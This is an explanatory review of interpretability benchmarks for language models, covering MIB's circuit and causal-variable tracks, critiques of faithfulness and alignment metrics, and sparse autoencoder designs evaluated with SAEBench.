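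Arad and colleagues describe this team's combined method as especially strong on CMD, but the margins are small. On eight of the nine model-task pairs it entered, its CMD was within 0.01 of the score for EAP-IG-inputs. On the ninth, multiple choice with Llama-3.1, it scored 0.45, which was worse than EAP-IG-inputs (0.14) and plain EAP (0.09) but better than random circuits (0.74). CPR on the same task rose from 1.05 to 1.22, so a reader who saw only that score would have counted the result as an improvement. The private test set for this task has only 50 questions, but the baselines were tested on the same ones. Nikankin and colleagues had developed the method on the three smaller models, because integer programming becomes very slow as the number of edges grows, and it may not carry over to a larger model.

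The remaining team scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. The method's CMD on the two-name task was 0.02 with GPT-2 small and 0.57 with Qwen-2.5. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and that the best method depends on the metric.

Some of the gains are also smaller than the differences between versions of the same baseline. On the public test set for Gemma-2 and the two-name task, Mueller and colleagues report a CPR of 3.70 for EAP-IG-inputs, while Nikankin and colleagues, who built the circuits greedily, report 5.62. Mondorf and colleagues also warn that they could not precisely reproduce the published baselines. The leaderboard avoids most of this problem by scoring every entry the same way, and it stayed open after the competition. Researchers also use the track outside the competition. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in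 the Neuron Basis* (2026) used it to test a replacement for the gradient calculation in EAP and EAP-IG.

### A circuit known in advance

A circuit can match the model's output without containing the edges the model relies on, so MIB includes a fifth model with a planted circuit. This model is a small transformer with 6 layers of 4 attention heads, and it performs the two-name task through a simplified version of the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues trained it with the methods of InterpBench, an earlier benchmark of models with known circuits. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.5.

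The table compares this score with CMD on the same task in two ordinary models. "EAP with averages" replaces activations with their average over the dataset instead of using a counterfactual input. The information flow routes method compares the vectors passing between components without intervening on the model.

| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | CMD, Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
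|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP with averages | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Mask method | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

The rankings agree on little besides EAP-IG-activations. Exact patching has the best CMD on GPT-2 small but did worse than random on the planted circuit. EAP with averages came second on the planted circuit, but its CMD on GPT-2 small is about nine times that of the leading methods. EAP-IG-inputs, which Mueller and colleagues rate the best method overall, found the planted circuit no better than information flow routes did.

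Mueller and colleagues give two possible reasons why exact patching did poorly. They ran it on fewer examples because it is so slow, and it measures each edge alone, which may not predict what happens when many edges change together. Having fewer examples seems unlikely to explain the score of 0.28, because noise should pull the score towards 0.5. A score this far below 0.5 means the method tended to rank the true edges last.

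The columns cover different models, so they aren't enough to show that CMD is misleading. The planted model is tiny, and a network that researchers force to use a chosen algorithm may respond to patching in ways that ordinary networks don't. Still, a method's failure on the planted circuit needs explaining. Arad and colleagues list no planted-circuit scores for the methods entered in the shared task, so we don't know whether the methods that improved CPR are also better at finding true circuits.

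### Patching choices change the score

Methods that find circuits with counterfactual activations did better on CMD than methods that use average activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because MIB also tests the circuits with counterfactual activations. On the planted circuit, EAP with averages was slightly ahead. Part of the advantage on CMD may therefore come from using the same kind of activations as the test.

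Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, had already studied how much such choices matter. They compared seven earlier circuit analyses and found that no two had used the same patching procedure. They then remeasured Wang and colleagues' circuit for the two-name task, which had recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference, using other reasonable methods. Scores were substantially higher when they patched edges instead of whole components, and lower when they used activations from single counterfactual sentences instead of averages. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The version that best matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, with specific edges at specific positions in the sentence, had a median score well over 100%.

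The faithfulness score even depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the averages gives 80%, but averaging the two percentages gives 125%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures by averaging the percentages. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the percentage varied enormously from prompt to prompt, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

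The correct circuit can itself depend on the ablation procedure, as Miller and colleagues showed using tiny networks compiled from known programs. One program computes what share of the tokens so far are the letter x, and one edge in its network carries only information about token positions. Positions are the same in every input, so counterfactual patching replaces this information with an identical copy and the output stays the same. Replacing it with zeros destroys it, and the network fails. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit only when the procedure uses zeros. Three discovery algorithms had earlier seemed to miss part of the true circuit in such networks, because the researchers had defined that circuit with zeros while the algorithms used counterfactual activations. When the definitions matched and all three algorithms worked on edges, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

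The choice of patching partly defines the task. In the two-name task, patching with zeros reveals the parts that make the model produce a name at all, while patching with counterfactual sentences that use other names isolates the choice between names. MIB fixes a counterfactual for every example, which makes the comparison between methods fair, but the ranking could change under another version of the task.

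### Hypothesis tests and rival circuits

A score also needs a standard to compare it with. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns three properties of an ideal circuit into statistical tests and applies them to six published circuits. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the examples. In the independence test, the performance of the rest of the network without the circuit should be unrelated to the full model's performance. The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges. It adds a random path to the circuit, measures how much removing one of the added edges changes the output, and repeats this many times to estimate the effect of an edge that doesn't matter. An edge of the real circuit is probably unnecessary if removing it has no larger effect than this estimate.

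The two circuits that came from compiled programs, out of six, passed all three tests. Two others came from very small models. One, for continuing repeated text, passed independence and minimality, and the other, for completing Python documentation, passed only minimality. The two-name circuit and a "greater-than" circuit, both from GPT-2 small, failed all three tests. The greater-than circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of the edges in the two-name circuit and about half of those in the greater-than circuit without much effect on faithfulness.

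The tests are strict, and both GPT-2 circuits did much better on an easier comparison. They were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, so the original researchers had clearly found something real. But a common check, removing the circuit to see how much damage this does, turned out to be unreliable. With counterfactual patching, removing either of these circuits did more damage than patching the entire model.

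If half the edges of a circuit are dispensable, other circuits might perform equally well. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, examined how much circuits change when the search is repeated. They used EAP and its variants on three tasks in GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2. They measured the similarity of two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either.

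When Méloux and colleagues redrew the examples at random from the same dataset, the average overlap was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 72% of their edges. Overlap rose to about 0.8 when they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts. It was lower in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small. They tentatively suggest an overlap of 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

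Settings could matter even more than data. For the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one configuration of EAP-IG-inputs found a 28-edge circuit whose prediction differed from the full model's on 19% of examples. Another configuration found a 10-edge circuit that differed on 20%. The two circuits share only three edges, judging by the reported overlap of 0.086. A benchmark that measured only this error would rate them almost equally, although they give very different accounts of where the model does the task.

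This suggests, but does not prove, that circuits are not unique. Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability, which they measured, from non-identifiability, which would mean that even unlimited data could not single out one circuit. Better estimates might remove some of the instability. Some of the disagreement may also be over unimportant edges, since their measure counts all edges equally and could miss a stable core. Still, a faithful circuit from a single run is weak evidence that its edges are the ones that matter to how the model works.

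### Findings about the models

Most of the competition's results concern methods, but some tell us about models. The most encouraging of these is that some behaviours need few edges. On arithmetic with Llama-3.1, the CMD of EAP-IG-inputs rounds to 0.00. With MIB's circuit sizes, this is possible only if circuits with 5% of the edges already bring *f* to within about 0.125 of 1. The information that distinguishes one sum from another can therefore travel through a small part of this model. As with any score based on patching, this doesn't count the parts of the network that the original and counterfactual inputs both need.

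An edge's importance also varies between inputs. In Nikankin and colleagues' tests, 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small on the two-name task, and 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple choice, had positive scores on some samples and negative scores on others. Some of this variation is error in the gradient estimates. Méloux and colleagues separated that error from real variation by also computing exact effects in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across inputs was often about half its average, while the standard deviation of its EAP scores often exceeded their average. EAP therefore adds a lot of noise to effects that already vary. This means a single circuit for a task is an average over inputs that the model may handle in somewhat different ways.

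Neither finding explains what any component does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that MIB and similar benchmarks evaluate only how well methods locate a circuit, and that people still do most of the work of explaining it. It proposes a separate benchmark for explanations, built on models with planted circuits. Wang and colleagues could predict that repeating the right name would confuse GPT-2 small because they had worked out that some heads detect repeated names. They would not have thought of that experiment from a ranked list of edges, however faithful it was.

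## Causal variables: when a perfect score proves little

To explain a circuit rather than just list its edges, a researcher can start by guessing the algorithm it implements. For example, people usually add 17 and 25 by adding the ones digits, carrying a 1 and adding it to the tens. If a language model does the same, some part of its activations should hold the carry. A quantity like the carry is called a causal variable. Researchers test for one by changing the activations thought to hold it and checking whether the model's answer changes as it would in the algorithm.

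### Swapping the carry between two sums

MIB's second track scores methods for finding causal variables. Mueller and colleagues explain the test with the sums 17 + 25 and 30 + 47:

1. In 17 + 25, the algorithm adds 7 and 5, writes 2 and carries 1. The tens digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 42.
2. In 30 + 47, the ones digits add up to 7, so the carry is 0 and the answer is 77.
3. With a carry of 0, the tens digit of 17 + 25 would be 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. The algorithm therefore predicts 32, which is the right answer to neither sum.
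4. The researcher patches the part of the activation that supposedly holds the carry from the run on 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25.

If the model now answers 32, it has behaved as the hypothesis predicts. An answer of 42 would mean that the copied part had no effect, and 77 would suggest that it held the whole answer and not just the carry. The score over many pairs is called interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

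IIA = pairs where the model's answer after the swap matches the algorithm's prediction / all pairs tested

The score of a swap that does nothing depends on how the pairs are chosen. In about half of all random pairs the two carries are equal, so the algorithm predicts no change, and such a swap would score about 50%. MIB takes only half of its pairs at random. In the other half the carry always differs, as in 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, so a swap that does nothing would score about 25% overall.

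### Distributed alignment search

A variable need not sit in any single dimension of an activation. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a tiny network that computes "*x*₁ and *x*₂", where 1 means true and 0 means false. It has two hidden units:

*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂  and  *h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

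The network answers "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is above 1.8. Suppose we run it on (0, 1) and want to swap in the value of *x*₁ from (1, 1), which should change the answer to "true". Copying *h*₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". But the two hidden values are the input rotated by 20 degrees, so if we rotate them back, copy the first coordinate and rotate forward again, we get 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, and the answer is "true".

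In a large network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it:

1. Choose a layer, a token position and the number of coordinates that the variable may use. Keep the model's weights fixed.
2. Start with a random rotation. For each pair of inputs, rotate both activations, copy the chosen coordinates from one to the other, rotate back and let the model finish.
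3. Adjust the rotation to raise the probability that the model gives to the algorithm's predicted answer, and repeat.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis. A later version of DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates to use. In both versions, the search optimises a smooth form of the score itself, so a high IIA partly measures how well the search worked.

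Geiger and colleagues got perfect scores on two tasks. In one, a small network saw two pairs of objects and judged whether both pairs matched or neither did. DAS reached an IIA of 100% for an algorithm that determines whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. A search over groups of single units reached only 60%.

The other task used BERT, an older language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when they differ by a single word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. DAS again reached 100%, for a variable recording whether the first word entails the second. But a further rotation split the same coordinates into one part for each word's identity, with an IIA of 97% to 98%. The coordinates apparently stored the two words rather than the relation between them. The same test on the equality network scored 51%, about chance, so that network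 does seem to represent the relation.

### MIB's second track

One of the track's tasks comes from RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about cities. It tests whether a method can change one attribute without changing the others. If we swap Tokyo's continent into a run about Paris, the model should complete "Paris is on the continent of" with "Asia", but it should still answer "French" when asked about the language of Paris. Half the prompts are about the swapped attribute and half are about another one. Copying the whole activation therefore fails on roughly half the prompts, and so does a swap that changes nothing.

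The track also covers multiple-choice questions, where the hypothesis is that the model first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. Suppose the right answer is fourth in one question and second in another, and the questions use different letters for their options. Replacing the first question's position with the other's should make the model give the letter of the first question's second option. Replacing the letter instead should make it give the other question's correct letter.

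Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with methods that swap coordinates chosen from a fixed set. The coordinates were single dimensions of the activation, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) or SAE latents. The table shows IIA in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| What the method swaps | Answer position, Gemma-2 | City's continent, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama-3.1 |
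|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates learned by DAS | 79 (96) | 75 (84) | 52 (66) |
| Single dimensions | 56 (76) | 63 (65) | 52 (64) |
| Principal components | 55 (74) | 63 (65) | 47 (61) |
| SAE latents | 48 (57) | 64 (70) | 41 (60) |
| The whole activation | 43 (69) | 48 (64) | 35 (46) |

DAS had or tied for the best average in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and variable that the track scores by IIA. This is unsurprising, since only DAS builds its directions for the specific variable. The result for SAEs is more informative, because the same procedure chose among latents and among single dimensions. Averaged over layers, the latents beat the single dimensions in only one of 16 combinations, by one point. Someone who already knows which variable to look for seems to gain little from an SAE here.

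The track also produced some findings about models. The multiple-choice results support the two-step hypothesis, since DAS could change the position separately from the letter in many layers. In the two-name task, Mueller and colleagues returned to the four heads in GPT-2 small that pass on the repeated name and its position. When they assigned each variable whole heads, the best split used three heads for position and one for the name. Swapping learned directions within the heads worked even better.

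No method convincingly located a carry variable. Mueller and colleagues report chance-level results for Gemma-2 and only faint signs of success for Llama-3.1. They suggest that these models may not compute a carry, or may represent it in a way that no rotation can isolate.

### Gains from non-linear training

One team entered this track of the 2025 shared task, with two extensions of DAS. The non-linear method passes the features through a small neural network during training, which lets it blend them in ways that a rotation can't. The simpler "orthogonal" method drops this network and keeps only a tanh function, which squashes each value into the range from −1 to 1. Arad and colleagues report these average scores for Llama-3.1:

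| Variable | DAS | Orthogonal | Non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| City's country | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| City's language | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| Answer position | 77 | not entered | 81 |
| Carry | 54 | 53 | not entered |

The gains on RAVEL were large for this benchmark. Elsewhere they were small, with at most four points on multiple choice in either model the team entered and none on the carry variable.

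### Any algorithm in any network

In the same year, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with a flexible enough map, a network can get a perfect IIA for any algorithm that solves its task. The map must be invertible, so that one can get back from the new coordinates to an activation, but it may otherwise distort the space in any way. The theorem has five conditions:

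- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem holds because the map can compute the algorithm's variables itself, even if the network never does. Each activation identifies its input, so the map can compute the carry for 17 + 25 and store it in one coordinate, while the other coordinates encode the input. After the swap, the coordinates combine "17 + 25" with a carry of 0. No real input produces this combination, so the map can send it back to any activation that makes the network answer 32.

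A proof that such maps exist doesn't show that training can find them, so Sutter and colleagues trained some, using invertible neural networks. They first repeated Geiger and colleagues' equality task. With rotations, IIA dropped sharply by the third layer, which suggested that only earlier layers represented the equalities. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer distinguished the earlier layers from the later ones. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that agreement under interventions does not establish where a network represents a variable. Sutter and colleagues' most flexible map also scored over 80% on a network with random weights, where guessing gives 50%.

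The experiments on the two-name task used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The variable was whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Models of every size reached an alignment score of 100% with random weights. The largest model began to manage the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of the model's training. A non-linear map could also align the algorithm with the two smallest models, which never learned the task.

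### Restricting the map

One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. The theorem doesn't apply to them, and in the Pythia experiment their scores roughly followed the model's ability, approaching 100% only at the end of training. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case in which a pretrained large language model represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. A ban on non-linear maps would hide any such cases that exist. Sutter and colleagues also found that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so even a rotation may learn part of the task.

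A less restrictive option is to report how complex the map has to be. During training of the largest Pythia model, simpler and simpler maps became sufficient, until one or two layers were enough. That trend is informative about the model, unlike the eight-layer map's score, which stayed near-perfect throughout. But nobody has a principled way to trade complexity against accuracy, a problem researchers also debated for probes and never settled.

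Linear maps can also produce false variables. Mueller and colleagues had written that beating the baselines on the carry would take genuine progress. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) then did much better than rotations on the carry in Llama-3.1. Their map rotates the activation, then applies a linear transformation to just two coordinates. They argue that the variable they found this way is spurious.

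A made-up case shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation has a coordinate *a* that is +1 when the sum needs a carry and −1 when it doesn't, and later layers ignore it. Another coordinate, *b*, is 0 for all ordinary inputs, but later layers subtract 10 from the answer if it falls below −1 and add 10 if it rises above 1. Now use the new coordinates *a* and *b* − *a*:

- For 17 + 25, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so the new coordinates are (1, −1).
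- For 30 + 47, *a* = −1 and *b* = 0, so they are (−1, 1).
- Swapping the first coordinate into 17 + 25 gives (−1, −1). Converting back gives *a* = −1 and *b* = −2, and the model answers 32.

Every swap works, so IIA is 100%, but the map made the connection between *a* and *b* and the model never uses it.

In Llama-3.1, one direction separates sums with and without a carry, and a perpendicular direction shifts the answer by 10. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues deleted both directions, the model's accuracy on addition went from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of directions left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't normally use these two directions to add, but not proof, because models can compensate for deleted parts. The experiment also doesn't show whether Llama-3.1 computes a carry somewhere else.

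They used the same kind of map to find a variable that makes no sense. In a Pythia model, the map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural, as if English required "the man is" but "the woman are". A false hypothesis like this is a useful control, because if a method confirms it, the method's other discoveries need further evidence.

### New names and random networks

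Researchers can also test on held-out cases, but the value of the test depends on what they hold out. The non-linear maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, but their IIA was low on sentences with names absent from training. The proposed algorithm depends only on the order of the names, so it should work with any names. The low IIA therefore shows that the maps had learned something else. A good held-out test changes whatever should not matter if the hypothesis is true. The false carry variable, however, did well on held-out sums.

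Geiger and colleagues had already tested DAS on random networks in 2023. It could not raise IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. With the non-linear maps, random Pythia models scored 100%, so the same score on a trained model is no evidence that training produced the variable.

This control would probably miss the false carry. The map relied on a direction that shifts answers by 10, and an untrained network that can't add is unlikely to have such a direction. Deleting the supposed variable and trying a false hypothesis are better checks for that problem.

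### How the shared-task gains hold up

The gains don't seem to depend much on complex maps. On RAVEL, the orthogonal method matched the non-linear one, so the extra neural network was probably not what raised the scores. That network also runs only during training, so the final map may be much simpler than the ones in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. The lack of progress on the carry is also mildly reassuring, because a method that could construct any variable should have constructed that one.

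The evidence from held-out cases is weaker. The scores come from test examples, but Arad and colleagues report no test on cities that never appeared in training, which would be the equivalent of testing on new names. They also report no scores on random networks. They say the field needs more controls to ensure that these methods find variables in the model and don't learn the variables themselves. The extra 8 to 12 points on RAVEL show that the new methods are better at changing one fact about a city without disturbing the others, but we don't yet know whether they also come closer to how Llama-3.1 stores those facts.

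## Sparse autoencoders: what better reconstruction achieved

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no hypothesis or labelled examples, whereas distributed alignment search can only test for a variable that somebody has already thought of. Researchers train an SAE on activations from ordinary text, then try to work out what each latent represents from the texts that activate it. This makes SAEs attractive for finding things nobody expected, but it also means there is no list of correct features to score them against. From 2023 on, most work on SAEs therefore tried to improve how accurately they reconstruct activations from a given number of active latents, which can be measured without such a list.

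### Error against sparsity

The SAE design that spread in 2023 has two steps:

*f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)  and  *x̂* = *Df* + *c*

The encoder *E* turns the activation *x* into a much longer list *f*, with one value per latent. ReLU changes negative values to zero, and a latent counts as active if its value is above zero. The decoder *D* holds one direction per latent. The reconstruction *x̂* is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's value, plus a constant. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to lower this loss:

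loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (sum of the values in *f*)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes latents towards zero, and λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, an SAE could use thousands of latents for every token, too many for anyone to interpret. A higher λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. Researchers train several SAEs with different values of λ and plot the error against L0, the average number of active latents per token. A new design counts as an improvement if it has a lower error at the same L0.

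One measure of error is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures. Another, loss recovered, puts the reconstruction into the running model and checks how well the model still predicts text:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

"With zeros" means that zeros replace the whole activation. If a model's prediction loss is normally 2, but 12 with zeros and 2.2 with the reconstruction, the SAE recovers 98% of the loss. Zeros do so much damage that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss, yet GPT-4 running on the reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% as much compute.

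### TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK

The penalty in the 2023 design also shrinks the values of active latents, which adds error without making anything sparser. For example, if a latent's correct value is 2 and λ is 1, the loss at a value of *f* is (2 − *f*)² + *f*, which is lowest at *f* = 1.5. Three designs from 2024 avoid this shrinkage.

TopK, which Gao and colleagues introduced to language models, drops the penalty. It keeps the *k* largest latent values for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 directly. Gao and colleagues also reduced the number of dead latents, which stop activating during training and waste computation. Up to 90% of latents died in their tests without countermeasures, but only 7% died in the 16-million-latent SAE trained with them.

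*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold. Suppose a latent's raw value is 5 when its feature is present and at most 1 when it isn't. An ordinary ReLU lets the small positive values through. Subtracting 1 from every value removes them but also reduces the 5 to 4, whereas a threshold of 1 removes them and leaves the 5 unchanged. The penalty also changes, from the sum of the latents' values to the number of active latents. Because this count changes in jumps, its slope can't be used to set the threshold during training, so the researchers estimated the slope of the count's average over many inputs.

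*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of tokens, whereas TopK gives every token the same number. In the paper's tests, some tokens activated a single latent and others more than 80.

| Design | Effect on the trade-off |
|---|---|
| TopK | Better than the 2023 design, by a margin that grows with the size of the SAE |
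| JumpReLU | As good as TopK, and often slightly better |
| BatchTopK | Better than TopK on both models tested. Better than JumpReLU on GPT-2 small, but mixed on Gemma-2 |

There is less evidence that these gains made SAEs easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues found that simple text patterns described TopK latents better than latents of the 2023 design, mainly because the patterns caught more of the cases where a latent was active. But Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that TopK, JumpReLU and an earlier design called Gated got similar ratings when five people rated latents from 81 SAEs without knowing which design each came from. They call JumpReLU "a mild improvement" over existing methods. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda did not test the interpretability of their design, but expected it to be about the same as TopK's because the two are so similar.

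The trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction becomes meaningless at the extreme. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per token, by giving each possible activation its own latent. This lookup table would get the best possible score. Real SAEs are far from this extreme, but they have a milder form of the same problem.

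### The "starts with S" latent

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested whether SAE latents detect the first letter of a word. It mostly used Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma-2 models. In one SAE, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score is 0.81, where 1 would mean no false alarms or misses. Yet it does not activate on "short", a word that the model can spell. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead.

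A small calculation shows why training produces this. Let *s* be the direction for "starts with S" and *t* the direction for everything else about the word "short". Suppose that both have length 1, that they are perpendicular, and that the activation for "short" is *s* + *t*. An SAE could handle this word in two ways:

- Use one latent for *s* and one for *t*. Both are active with value 1, so the penalty is 2λ.
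- Use a single latent that points along *s* + *t*. Its value is √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ.

Both reconstructions are exact, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty and uses fewer latents. The "starts with S" latent still has to be active on other S words and inactive on "short". The encoder can do this by subtracting the amount of *t* from the amount of *s*, which gives 1 on other S words and 0 on "short". The specific latent has absorbed the general one for this word, so Chanin and colleagues call the effect feature absorption.

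A toy experiment with four known features confirmed the cause of absorption. An SAE recovered all four features perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only with another, absorption appeared, and the two unrelated features were unaffected. Hierarchies like this are common. For example, every pig is a mammal, and everything red has a colour.

The real case matched the calculation. Latent 1085 points only slightly along the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as much as latent 6510 does, but it is about five times as active on "short", so it contributes a similar amount. Switching it off damaged the model's spelling of "short" far more than switching off any other latent. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085, switching the latent off had little effect.

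Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common with larger dictionaries and with fewer active latents, so changes that improve the reconstruction trade-off can make absorption worse. Someone who found a latent that seemed to detect deception would not know which kinds of deception it missed, and could not find out by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

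Sparsity can also distort features by merging independent ones or splitting one into parts. An SAE could represent ten colours and ten shapes with 20 latents, two active at a time, but sparsity favours 100 latents such as "red triangle", because only one is active at a time. An SAE might also split a feature into one latent for words that start with a capital L and another for words that start with a small l. Chanin and colleagues don't consider splitting a serious problem, since people can easily recognise the parts.

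### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training objective to prevent absorption. A Matryoshka SAE nests several dictionaries inside one another. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors of the five reconstructions.

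If the latent for "starts with S" is in the first group and the one for "short" is in a later one, the first group has to reconstruct the word "short" without the "short" latent. Its "starts with S" latent must therefore be active on that word, or the first reconstruction will lack the direction *s*. Absorption can still happen between two latents in the same group.

The table compares this SAE with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE of the same size, trained on the same layer of Gemma-2 with the same data. Both have 40 active latents per token on average.

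| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in activations explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

This SAE took about 50% longer to train and its reconstruction was slightly worse, so anyone who kept only the changes that improved reconstruction would have discarded it.

Matryoshka training leaves other problems open. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that it does not guarantee that the same useful features reappear when someone repeats the training or changes the sparsity. Work on newer hierarchical designs, such as *Tree SAE* (2026), still measures progress by absorption, splitting and merging.

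### SAEBench

A broader comparison came from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*. They trained more than 200 SAEs in seven architectures, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents and an L0 from 20 to 1,000, on Gemma-2 and a small Pythia model. They scored them on eight metrics:

| Metric | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text from the reconstructions |
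| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a latent well enough to predict which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | Whether one latent, or a few, can classify texts by sentiment, profession or language |
| Absorption | How far other latents replace the main latents for a first letter |
| RAVEL | Whether swapping latents changes one fact about a city or person but not others |
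| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting a few latents removes a misleading cue from a classifier |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting the latents for one category harms only the probe for that category |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biology knowledge but not other knowledge |

To test spurious correlation removal, researchers train a classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it learns to rely on gender as well as profession. They then delete the latents most closely tied to gender, usually 20 of them, and test the classifier on a balanced set. If its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, and a classifier trained directly on profession gets 95%, the score is (80 − 60) / (95 − 60) = 0.57. A high score requires a small group of latents to contain nearly all the information about gender and little about profession.

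With fewer than 100 active latents per token, BatchTopK recovered the most loss, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal (a variant with a different sparsity penalty) and the 2023 design. Matryoshka ranked fifth here, but in the usual range of 40 to 200 active latents it was best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. On absorption and spurious correlation removal, hierarchical SAEs led by 30% to 40%. Gated SAEs recovered more loss than P-anneal SAEs but did worse on absorption.

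Larger dictionaries also improved some scores and worsened others, so better reconstruction alone doesn't show that a larger SAE is better. Loss recovered and automated interpretability improved for every architecture. Absorption got worse for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka. As dictionaries grew, most architectures got worse at removing spurious correlations, while Matryoshka generally got better.

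These results have limits. The absorption metric covers only first letters, which is close to the problem Matryoshka SAEs were designed to solve. SAEBench and the Matryoshka work share two researchers and a benchmark, so their results are not independent evidence. Matryoshka's advantage at removing spurious correlations did not appear in the small Pythia model, perhaps because that model represents professions and gender less clearly. Some metrics are noisy, and sparse probing scores barely differ between architectures.

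Karvonen, Rager and colleagues also ran a random control, training SAEs on a one-billion-parameter Pythia model and on a copy with random weights. The SAEs for the trained model did much better on sparse probing and spurious correlation removal, but those for the random model scored higher on targeted probe perturbation. The researchers warn against comparing the two models' scores on this last metric, because probes on a random network start from a lower accuracy. The metric can still rank SAEs for the same model, but a high score does not show that an SAE has found something the model learned.

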